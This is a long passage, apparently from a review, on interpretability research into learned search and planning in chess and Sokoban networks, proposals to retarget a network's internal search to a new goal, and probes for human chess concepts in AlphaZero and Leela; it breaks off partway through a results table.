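In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, p.b. argues that the network may simply have learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. For example, it could have learned that a knight move to g6 often wins when Black's king is in the corner and White's rook can reach the h-file, along with exceptions such as a black knight that guards h4 or a black bishop that can block the check on h6. A network that relies on such a pattern also needs information about h4, so patching that square would hurt its performance in the same way.

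The two explanations imply different performance on new positions. A network with a general procedure for looking ahead can play out a combination that never occurred in training, whereas a stored pattern works only where the training games covered its details.

To test this, p.b. took problems by chess composers, who usually try to make the solution hard to guess, and kept 1,895 in which White has only one winning move. The network found the first move in slightly more than half of them. p.b. reasoned that if the network was looking ahead to the mate, longer mates should be harder for it, and it should be much more confident of winning when it finds the right move. But the network solved longer mates more often than short ones, and it gave White a winning chance of about 40% in the mates it solved, only slightly above the roughly 30% in those it missed. When White was far behind in material,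 the estimate dropped to about zero, even in problems where the network chose the winning move.

p.b. notes that short chess problems tend to start with more surprising moves, so the result on longer mates may reflect the problems more than Leela. On the forced mates in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, a newer Leela network did much worse as the mates got longer, though that test required every move to be right. A co-author of the look-ahead paper replied to p.b. that the network had probably guessed many of the first moves. The filter with the small network was meant to remove puzzles that can be solved by guessing.

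Later figures from Sandmann and colleagues support that reply. In puzzles that had passed a similar filter, the network's value output gave the player a 63.0% chance of winning when the network found the solution and 21.6% when it discarded the solution. Confidence was therefore higher on these puzzles when the network found the right move, though a network that recognised familiar patterns would show the same difference.

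The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. The post accepts that Leela's network might use a lot of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead, and the author who replied expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. Cruz also says the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A better test would remove one kind of combination from the training games and check whether the network still finds it, but this requires training a new network.

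### Correct moves that the last layers discard

Whatever produces the look-ahead, the network may not play the move that the look-ahead supports. To see how the choice develops, Sandmann and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to extract a move from every layer of the same Leela network. For each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and used the network's normal output stage to convert the result into move probabilities.

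Playing strength rose with depth, but unevenly. In a tournament between the layers, the ratings were 993 for layer 5, only 1,082 for layer 10, 1,670 for layer 13, and 2,268 for the full network. The top-ranked move often changes completely between the early layers and the output. In one puzzle that the network solves with a knight sacrifice, the early layers rank captures highest, layers 9 and 10 rank a queen check that loses the queen highest, and layer 12 ranks a quiet rook move highest. The sacrifice then gets a probability of 49% in layer 13 and 88% in the final output.

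In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first in some middle layer but no longer does by the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using filters based on those in the look-ahead paper, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They included only puzzles in which the network would find every later winning move once the earlier ones had been played.

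In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice. Nearly half end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the network instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. The filters favour sacrifices, which raises the 87.3% figure. But sacrifices are also more common among forgotten puzzles in an unfiltered set of 10,000, where 57% of the forgotten puzzles and 26% of the solved ones involve a sacrifice.

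In the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead worked much as it does when the network finds the right move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles because the middle layers favor checks and captures, and so could have chosen many correct sacrifices without any look-ahead. Patching the third move's destination again had an unusually large effect. In 61.6% of cases, removing the single weight in head 12 still had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

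This doesn't prove that the middle layers found the move *because* of the look-ahead. For a more direct test, Sandmann and colleagues used 2,068 forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and still had the correct move in first place after the second-to-last layer. Removing the single weight in head 12 pushed the move out of first place in 29.9% of them, while removing the rest of the head did so in 9.8%. When they also removed the corresponding weight in a second head, the share rose to 44.4%. These are minimum figures, because the information can take other routes through the network. Still, in many of the puzzles, the middle layers may simply have given a high rank to an aggressive move that happened to be right.

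In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, must have displaced it.

### A preference for cautious moves

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the change to what they call "safety priors". The term refers to cautious chess, such as protecting one's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, not to AI safety.

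To measure this caution, they used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, including those for king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much each term would change on average if the program chose moves with that layer's probabilities. For example, if a layer gives a 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 20, the average change is +1 point. The early and middle layers gave more probability to moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers gave increasing probability to moves that protect the player's own king and limit the opponent's threats.

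The researchers then tested whether this preference causes the network to discard correct moves. They used steering, adding a fixed set of numbers to the network's internal state while it runs. They calculated these numbers from ordinary game positions, not puzzles, to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Steering after layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In the unfiltered set, it raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 newly solved and 129 lost. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

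So the preference clearly matters, but steering does more than restore discarded moves, since it also solved 34.4% of the unfiltered puzzles in which no layer had found the answer. It seems to make the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because their solutions so often involve sacrifices. Aggression may not help in games, where the Leela network that *Beyond Search-Imitation* trained only on puzzles became weaker.

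Sandmann and colleagues don't know how the network produces the preference, and Stockfish's terms only approximate whatever the network has learned about caution. They found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they checked, but they ran the look-ahead and steering tests on just one network.

The last layer also helps the network far more than it hurts it. It adds about 600 points to the network's rating, and without it the network would choose the right first move in only 76.7% of the 23,601 solved puzzles. A rule like "don't give away a piece for an attack" is good advice in most positions, but in the forgotten puzzles the network applies something like it to positions where the attack wins.

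Finding an algorithm in a network therefore does not show that the algorithm decides the output. If a researcher had found Leela's look-ahead, confirmed that it was active and used it to predict the network's moves, the predictions would have been right in the solved puzzles and wrong in the forgotten ones. The researcher could not have told the two kinds of puzzle apart by examining the look-ahead alone.

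### How the outer search recovers the move

The forgotten puzzles probably reflect a mistake in how the network generalises, much like KataGo's mistake with ring-shaped groups. Training rewards the network for matching the results of a search, not for solving puzzles, so the search itself might have favoured other moves. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running Leela's self-play search on each forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had produced the network's training data. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, and it received the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the training target would have put nearly all its weight on the solution, but they probably never did.

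Leela's mistake is much easier to correct. The network typically gives the correct move a prior of about 16%, so the search soon visits it. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the network's chosen move. On average, it gives the player a 75.6% chance of winning after the correct move, up from 21.6% in the puzzle position. In Plaskett's Puzzle, by contrast, the network also misjudged the positions after the winning move.

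To get the 97.0% estimate, a program has to make the winning move and run the network again, which is already a small search. The figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network identifies the winning move in the puzzle position but gives it a low probability. In that position, the policy and value outputs agree. The 21.6% estimate is close to the average of the estimates after each legal move, weighted by how likely the network is to play that move.

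Sandmann and colleagues also measured how much search the engine needs to recover the move. For comparison, they ran a version that takes its prior from the second-to-last layer.

| Positions searched | Solved with the final layer's prior | Solved with the second-to-last layer's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
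| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first figure is zero by definition, since these are the puzzles the network gets wrong. A search of 2,048 positions, tiny for a modern engine, solves almost all of them. The final layer's bias toward cautious moves means the search must examine more positions to find the solution, but it hardly ever prevents the search from finding it.

Language models often have no such outer search. Sandmann and colleagues argue that a similar preference could be harder to correct in models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning. This training samples complete chains of reasoning and rewards those that reach a correct answer, so if the model almost never samples such a chain, there is almost nothing to reward. Leela's search, by contrast, can find that an unlikely move is good and then give it more visits. The argument is plausible, but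 the experiments cover only chess.

### Planning in Sokoban networks

Researchers have described learned planning in more detail for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The player must push boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The networks in these studies are recurrent: they run the same three layers three times for each move and carry their internal state over to the next. They can therefore repeat a planning step with the same weights, which Leela's transformer can't. Their programmers didn't build in a search or a world model.

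*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning: the network has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. The researchers trained probes to read from the network which way it would next push a box off each square. Together, the probes' readings formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the network replaced an obvious route that didn't work with a longer one. It extended paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. When the researchers changed the plans inside the network, its behaviour changed too.

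Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to explain how a network of this type builds its plans. Its state consists of 96 channels, each with one number for every square. In some channels, a high number on a square means "a box on this square will go right", and other channels do the same for the other directions. The planning then works roughly as follows:

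1. The network marks the first steps of possible paths next to the boxes and targets.
2. Certain weights copy a mark to the next square in the same direction. Weaker ones allow a turn, so paths tend to go straight until something blocks them.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights spread these back along the path and erase its last steps, which allows another route to form.
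4. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

This includes the comparison between alternatives that is hard to demonstrate in Leela. The evidence that the plan determines the action is also better. Taufeeque and colleagues made the network take a different action in 86.3% of cases by editing the channels for box movements. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The researchers also used their description to extend the network's abilities. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after they increased the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4.

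Sokoban probably makes this kind of planning easier to find. A path either gets a box to its target or runs into an obstacle, so the network can often follow a plan all the way to its goal. A chess network usually has to stop much earlier and rely on its learned evaluation. Even in the Sokoban network, the researchers could not determine what 21 of the 96 channels do.

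## Whether a search can be given a new goal while its heuristics stay the same

Because self-play stores AlphaZero's objective in its evaluation, editing the objective afterwards changes few of its moves without retraining. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a way to change the goal of a system that has learned to search, by editing the network directly. The post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls the strategy "Just Retarget the Search". It has three steps:

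1. Find the network's internal representation of whatever we want it to aim for, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the search process inside the network.
3. Set the goal of that search to the representation from step 1.

Wentworth assumes that the network's concepts are similar enough to human ones for researchers to recognise them, which Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth also assumes that the network plans with a general search that takes a goal as an input. Wentworth accepts that either assumption could be false, and expects complications even if both are true. Researchers would probably have to build the goal out of the network's concepts, because they wouldn't find it already there. They might also have to repeat the procedure throughout training, while the search was still forming.

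### Why a heuristic may fit only one goal

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that trained models probably don't contain this kind of search. Shah also argued, using the example of A* ("A star") search, that retargeting might fail even if they did.

A* finds the shortest route between two points. It keeps a list of partial routes, and for each one it adds the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance left. It always extends the route with the lowest total. The estimate, called the heuristic, keeps A* from exploring in every direction. As long as the heuristic never overestimates the distance left, the first complete route that A* takes from its list is the shortest.

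Suppose A* is looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, about 1,140 miles by road, and its heuristic is the straight-line distance to Seattle. We then change the destination to Phoenix but keep the heuristic. A* first explores the places with the lowest total of distance travelled plus heuristic. Phoenix is about 370 miles from Los Angeles by road and about 1,110 miles from Seattle in a straight line, so its total is about 1,480. No point on the direct road to Seattle has a total above 1,140, so A* would explore that road all the way to Seattle before it reached Phoenix.

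Shah argues that changing the goal means changing the heuristic too, and it's unclear how researchers would do that. A* heuristics are already very specific to their goal, and Shah expects those of a much more powerful system to be even more specialised. A model that can perform 10^15 operations also can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, and pick the best, but most of the selection would happen earlier, in choosing which plans to consider, and giving the final comparison a new goal wouldn't change which plans those are.

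Another commenter applied this to Stockfish. If we wanted it to have as many pawns as possible, its estimates of which moves tend to win would no longer help, and its endgame tables would be useless. (Taken literally, this goal is trivial because players start with eight pawns and never gain any, but keeping them for as long as possible would make the same point.) Some of Stockfish's search rules would also stop working well. For example, null-move pruning would often go wrong because a player who only wants to keep pawns may be happy to pass.

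### Heuristics from dropped constraints

Wentworth answered that a system can generate new heuristics automatically through *relaxation*, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints and using the solution of the easier problem as a guide. In a maze, for example, the system can ignore the walls. The shortest route is then a straight line, and its length is a useful estimate of the real distance. If the exit moves, the system can draw a new line without further training.

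Wentworth also argued that many heuristics depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. A follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), gives the example of someone with a full calendar planning a trip to the grocery store. It makes sense to find a free time slot before choosing a store. The same rule works for planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday, because time is short for all of them. It would be a poor rule for any of these if the person had plenty of free time.

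Some heuristics still work when a search is given a new goal, and others don't. Straight-line distance is calculated from the current position and the goal, so it adapts as soon as the goal changes. AlphaZero's evaluation takes only the position as input. The goal was the same in every training game, so nothing in training required the network to represent it separately from everything else it learned about chess.

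Relaxation also works much better for mazes than for chess. If we drop the rule that the opponent gets to move, nearly every position becomes an easy win, and the heuristic hardly distinguishes good positions from bad ones.

### Where the two researchers still disagreed

Shah and Wentworth turned out to have different systems in mind. Shah had imagined a system that is itself one large A* search with a single built-in goal. Training such a system would presumably fill its heuristic with shortcuts that work only for that goal. Wentworth had imagined a system that uses search as a tool. Another part of the system formulates a problem and passes it to the search, which returns a plan.

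Shah asked what retargeting would mean in a system like that, since it already gives its search new goals all the time. Wentworth replied that researchers should change only the "outermost call". To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a search might call itself to find routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento and from Sacramento to Portland. The trip to Seattle is the outermost call. If researchers change that destination to Denver, the search will choose new intermediate stops by itself.

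Shah agreed that a trained model could plausibly work this way and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail, though it was unclear where such a system would store its concepts. Shah still expected real systems to be closely tuned to the tasks they were trained on, with search playing "a more cursory role".

Shah doubted that we could retarget an adult human's search even if we fully understood the brain and could edit it. Wentworth thought we basically could, because people already take on quite arbitrary goals. For example, one acquaintance's job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and getting books to other countries by Christmas. But Wentworth added that most people seem to spend most of their time acting on stored habits.

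The remaining disagreement is mostly an empirical one about what training produces. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training favours compact solutions. Wentworth built on this in a follow-up post, adding that a system facing many different problems can save space by learning one search that handles all of them. Such a search is useful even to a system with only one final goal, because it can also solve the subproblems. Ivan Vendrov replied that this second advantage exists only in recurrent networks, and so not in today's usual transformers.

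AlphaZero and Leela can't settle the question because they trained on a single goal. They are the kind of system Shah imagined, and their evaluations are as specialised as Shah would predict. A system trained on thousands of different goals might learn something closer to what Wentworth describes.

### A corridor with the old values

A small example shows how much search it takes to overcome a heuristic for the wrong goal. A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and a program can move left, move right or stay. Its goal used to be cell 4. Training stored a value of 0.9^(4−s) for each cell s, which is 1 at cell 4, 0.9 at cell 3, 0.81 at cell 2, 0.729 at cell 1 and about 0.656 at cell 0. The factor of 0.9 is a discount. Each move before a reward reduces the reward's value by 10%, so arriving sooner is worth more.

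We now move the goal to cell 0 but keep the stored values. Reaching cell 0 scores 1 and ends the run. The program starts at cell 2 and tries every sequence of moves up to a fixed depth.

| Moves searched | Best score going right | Best score going left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.66 | Right, to the old goal |
| 2 | 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 | 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 | Tie |
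| 3 | 0.9³ × 1 ≈ 0.73 | 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 | Left, to the new goal |

A search with a depth of two finds the new goal, but the old value of cell 4 gives an equal score. If the depth is three, the program would have to wait a move at cell 4 to use that value, so the discount breaks the tie in favor of the new goal.

In general, if the old goal is at least as close as the new one, the search depth must exceed the distance to the new goal. If the old goal is farther away, a depth equal to that distance is enough. From cell 1, for example, the program finds the new goal by searching one move ahead.

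A wrong first move makes the problem worse. With a search depth of one, the program moves from cell 2 to cell 4 and never leaves, because it would need to search five moves ahead to do so. If we had erased the stored values instead, the program would have wandered at random from cell 2 and eventually reached the new goal. With values trained for the new goal, searching one move ahead would be enough from any cell.

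Searching five moves ahead in a corridor takes little computation because there are few moves to choose from at each step. In a game with 30 legal moves per position, a new goal ten moves away could require searching 11 moves ahead, or about 1.8 × 10^16 sequences. Without pruning, searching them all would take more than a year at Stockfish's top speed.

Tamassia and Böhmer tested a related problem with AlphaZero-style programs in mazes of 64 squares. After training, they moved the gaps in two walls but left the goal in the same corner, so the network's values still led to where the gaps had been. When both gaps had switched sides, a standard AlphaZero search performed badly even with a relatively large search budget. A program that bumps into a wall stays where it is, and only the discount lowers the value of trying again, so the search can waste most of its visits in front of the wall.

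Tamassia and Böhmer solved this without changing the network. Their search always follows the highest values, keeps its tree from one move to the next and blocks any line that returns to an earlier square. It reached the goal even with a small search budget. Without the rule against revisiting squares, it almost never did, whatever the budget. A better search can therefore sometimes make up for outdated values, at least in a maze this small, where a search that doesn't revisit squares soon runs out of wrong ones to try.

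### When goals and knowledge separate exactly

Some systems store what they know in a form that allows an exact change of goal. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, start with a list of features, which are events that could be good or bad for an agent. The goal is a list of weights, w, one for each feature. The agent learns its *successor features*, ψ, the discounted total of each feature it can expect from now on if it keeps behaving in a particular way. The value of a situation is then

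V = ψ · w,

which means multiplying each expected total by its weight and adding up the results. A developer can change w and immediately get the correct value of the same behaviour under the new goal.

If a chess network gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, those probabilities are successor features, usually weighted 1, 0 and −1. Changing the weight of a draw to −1 reverses the ranking of the two positions below without retraining the network.

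| Position | Win | Draw | Loss | Value if a draw is 0 | Value if a draw is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.2 | −0.4 |

Changing a search's goal while keeping its heuristics works only for goals that the features can express. For example, no weighting of wins, draws and losses would make the program play to keep its pawns.

The probabilities also assume that both players play as before. The 60% chance of a draw in position B comes from games in which a draw was an acceptable result. A player who now considers a draw as bad as a loss would take more risks, turning some of those draws into wins and others into losses. The value of −0.4, which is correct for the old way of playing, may therefore be far off for a player who has adapted to the new goal.

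The corridor shows the same limit more clearly. Let the two features be arriving at cell 0 and arriving at cell 4. From cell 2, a program that always heads right has ψ = (0, 0.81). If we change the weights from (0, 1) to (1, 0), its value correctly drops to 0, since it will never reach the new goal. But every first move from cell 2 now has a value of 0, so the values don't favor turning around. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that successor features allow fast evaluation of a known policy but can't directly produce the best policy for an arbitrary new goal.

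Barreto and colleagues deal with this by storing successor features for several behaviours. For each possible action, the agent checks which stored behaviour would do best afterwards, and it picks the action with the highest result. If our program also stores ψ = (0.81, 0) for always heading left, it will go left as soon as the weights change. With exact values, this method is guaranteed to do at least as well as every stored behaviour. In a first-person 3D environment, the method performed very well on new tasks almost at once.

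They also prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best possible behaviour. With a discount factor γ, the shortfall is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the sum of three gaps:

- the gap between the real goal and the closest one that the features can express
- the gap between that goal and the closest one for which the agent has a stored behaviour
- the error in the learned values

With γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 20, so a gap of only 0.05 would allow a shortfall of 1, the most the program in the corridor can score. This is a worst case, and actual losses may be much smaller, but the guarantee is of little use for a goal that the features don't describe well.

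Newer methods make the goal an input to the network during training. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them. With *universal successor features*, one network learns to predict ψ for the best behaviour under any set of weights, so the agent doesn't need a separate stored behaviour for each goal. Another method needs no fixed list of features and can in theory represent any goal. But a network that covers more goals may be less accurate on each one. In a small grid world with 104 possible positions, the methods had similar total errors, but from different sources.

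These methods provide a learned heuristic that adapts to a new goal, which Wentworth's proposal needs. But their designers chose in advance where the goal would go and trained the network on many goals.

### Editing the goal inside a trained network

Researchers have also tried to change the goals of networks that weren't designed for it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that had been trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five squares in the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

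Researchers found 11 channels that tracked the cheese about halfway through a maze-solving network. Each channel is a grid of numbers that correspond to areas of the maze. The researchers set just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network, in one of these channels, to a high value. The network often went to the corresponding place instead of to the real cheese.

The edit worked only partly. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the average probability per step that the network would take the direct path there. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the network would follow a ten-step path without detour or delay only about 3% of the time, though it could still arrive later. Putting cheese on the square worked better than either edit,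 so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found. Squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner were also harder to target.

The network could be redirected to new targets, probably because the cheese had moved during training and the network had to learn to navigate to different places. The edit gives it a false location for the cheese. But training had covered only one corner, and the network navigated less reliably elsewhere, so the heuristic was only partly independent of the goal.

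Mini and colleagues also describe the network as having several goals that depend on the context, so there was no single goal to replace. They used three distances in the maze to predict whether the network would reach the cheese, and were right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese seemed to matter even for paths of the same length, although only the path would matter for an ideal maze solver. Subtracting a set of numbers associated with cheese made the network less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the same numbers didn't make it more likely.

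Bush and colleagues built Sokoban levels with a short and a long way to reach the same result, then edited the network's internal state to mark the short way as unused and the first step of the long way as planned. In the layer where this worked best, the network walked the long way in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively. An edit counted as successful only if the network still solved the level, so the successful edits changed the network's plan but not its final goal.

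Robotics researchers now use similar edits. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) describes a method for changing a trained robot policy's behaviour while it runs, without altering its weights. None of these experiments required the researchers to find a complete search process first.

### Doubts about looking for a search

Researchers can find it hard to agree on whether a network searches at all. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reported strong evidence that a Sokoban network makes and uses a plan, but very limited evidence that it searches, because the researchers had found neither several plans at once nor a way of choosing between them. Taufeeque and colleagues later examined the same network, found that stronger paths suppress weaker ones, and concluded that the network was a mesa-optimizer.

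One reason for such difficulties is that search takes very different forms. Binary search starts with all the options and discards half of those remaining at each step. Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, keeps a single option and adjusts it repeatedly. Monte Carlo tree search builds up its options one position at a time. A definition that covers all three has to be something like "start with some options, keep revising them, and end with one". That is too broad to help a researcher recognize search inside a network, but a narrower definition could easily miss the kind of search the network uses.

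In a network with a fixed number of layers, each learned step of a search could also count as a heuristic, so the difference between a search and a collection of heuristics may be a matter of degree.

Even a search that researchers understand well may not have a goal they can replace. The training reward for Sokoban includes a penalty of 0.1 for every step, and the network tends to choose short routes. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the numbers it stores for each path don't represent the path's length. The network extends all paths at about the same speed, so a shorter one usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the others. The researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes. The network therefore has no stored preference for short routes that somebody could find and edit.

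A more modest approach is to look for individual steps of a search, such as generating options, scoring them, comparing them and discarding some. These steps are easier to define than search as a whole, and researchers can learn from one without finding the others, as they did with the Sokoban networks.

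## What researchers have been able to read from learned evaluations

A chess network can rarely follow a plan to the end of the game, whereas the Sokoban networks often can. Explaining a chess network's moves therefore also means explaining how it judges positions.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it might have learned nothing that people would recognise. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested this in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number, such as one that returns 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They used the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and 116 functions of their own, for features such as pins, forks and pawn structure.

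They then trained probes to predict each concept from AlphaZero's activations. Each probe was a weighted sum of the 16,384 activations in one of the network's 20 blocks, trained with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. The probes learned from up to 100,000 positions from human games. The researchers trained separate probes for every block and for many stages of AlphaZero's training, so they could see where in the network and when in training each concept became readable.

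They scored most probes by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. A longer preprint of the same work, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score after ten blocks and 64,000 of the million training steps. Many other concepts became readable at around 32,000 steps. A few never did, and concepts about pawns were especially hard to read, perhaps because a probe with few non-zero weights can't account for so many pawns.

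In all 12 cases where the probe for Stockfish's total score rated White far higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search plays them out before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so McGrath and colleagues think its network has to look ahead a little. The information an evaluation needs to contain therefore depends partly on the search that uses it.

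### From concepts to the value output

The researchers also worked in the other direction and predicted AlphaZero's value output from a list of concepts c:

predicted value = tanh(w · c + b).

In this formula, w contains one weight per concept, b is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the list contained only differences in piece counts, the weights approached the piece values in chess books. With six broader Stockfish terms, material became important early in training, while king safety, mobility and threats gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik looked at games between successive versions before seeing these results. He also noticed an early improvement in judging material and a later one in king safety.

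The weights show how important the concepts are relative to each other, but not how much of the value output they explain together. The r² of 0.75 doesn't show this either, because it measures how well AlphaZero's activations predict *Stockfish's* score. At that r², the probe's typical error is still half the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores had a standard deviation of two pawns, the probe would typically be off by one pawn, which is enough to decide many games between strong players.

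Broad concepts also don't determine many of AlphaZero's individual move choices. When the researchers trained it a second time, the concepts developed in much the same way, but its preferred moves could differ completely. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four trained networks gave one reply a prior probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a similar probability to a different reply. Human experts consider the two replies about equally good.

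### Concepts that a network may not use

A probe can find a concept that the network never uses. Suppose a network stores only how mobile each side's pieces are, and mobility correlates with material at 0.8. A probe for material would then reach an r² of 0.64 (0.8²), although the network does not represent material separately.

Researchers usually test a concept's effect by changing it alone and checking whether the network's output changes, but chess concepts are hard to change separately. Suppose a queen stands between its king and an enemy rook. Moving the queen away removes the threat of its capture but also puts the king in check. Researchers can instead edit the network's activations, but this may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal play.

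Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, made such edits in a 15-layer Leela network. They studied how it chooses moves, not its value output. For each attention and feed-forward step, they trained a substitute to approximate the step's output using 16,384 *features*, only 30 of which can be active on any square. Features are usually easier to interpret than single neurons. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature or neuron responded to the same thing, and the feed-forward features averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for neurons.

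In one position, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network assigned this move a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it assigned to a pawn capture. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if Black's rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. The move's low probability also depended on White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%.

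Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence. Sandmann and colleagues found a similar preference for cautious moves in another Leela network. The edits show that these features affect the choice of move in this position, which a probe could not have shown.

### How much of the network people have checked

The substitutes contain 491,520 features in total. Lin and colleagues list 21 for which they wrote and tested a rule. In the table below, precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit its rule, and recall is how often the feature was active when the rule applied.

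| What the feature seems to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| A piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A check that will cost the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A threat of mate in one by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The simple features fit their rules almost perfectly, but the two tactical ones miss about nine in ten of the cases their rules cover. Lin and colleagues think this is partly because the network divides what people consider one concept into several finer ones. If so, a researcher who understands one of these features still has to find and understand the others. This would be expected if the network stores many rare special cases.

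Explaining one move also does little to explain another in the same position. For the network's two highest-rated moves in a position, the sets of 100 most influential features had only about 13 features in common on average, or 7% of the distinct features across both sets.

Lin and colleagues chose which features to describe, so the 21 may be unusually clear ones. Monroe and colleagues extracted 8,192 features from a related chess network and avoided this problem by annotating the first 20 from each layer, since the features are in arbitrary order. They found that interpretable features were common. McGrath and colleagues, however, used a different method on AlphaZero. They split each block's activations into 36 factors without starting from human concepts, and they could not explain most of the factors in the later blocks.

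These results are hard to turn into a percentage of the evaluation that people can read. Twenty-one features out of 491,520 is about 0.004%, but some features matter far more than others. Lin and colleagues' substitutes reproduce at least 60% of the variance in every step's output, but reproducing a step's output doesn't explain the step. A more direct test would be to predict the network's values in new positions using only the features people had understood. None of these results provides such a figure for AlphaZero's or Leela's value output.

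### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes for known concepts can't find ideas that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas with a method they had first described in a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, preferred different moves. In each one, they compared the line that AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines from the same search. They then looked for a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer, such that

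v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a worse one. Many lists satisfy this, so the method picks the one with the smallest total of absolute weights. Each such list is a candidate concept.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed the next two tests. First, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know the concept and trained it on example positions. They kept the concept only if this version got better at finding the final version's moves in new examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they required the concept to fit the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

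Four grandmasters, all with world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
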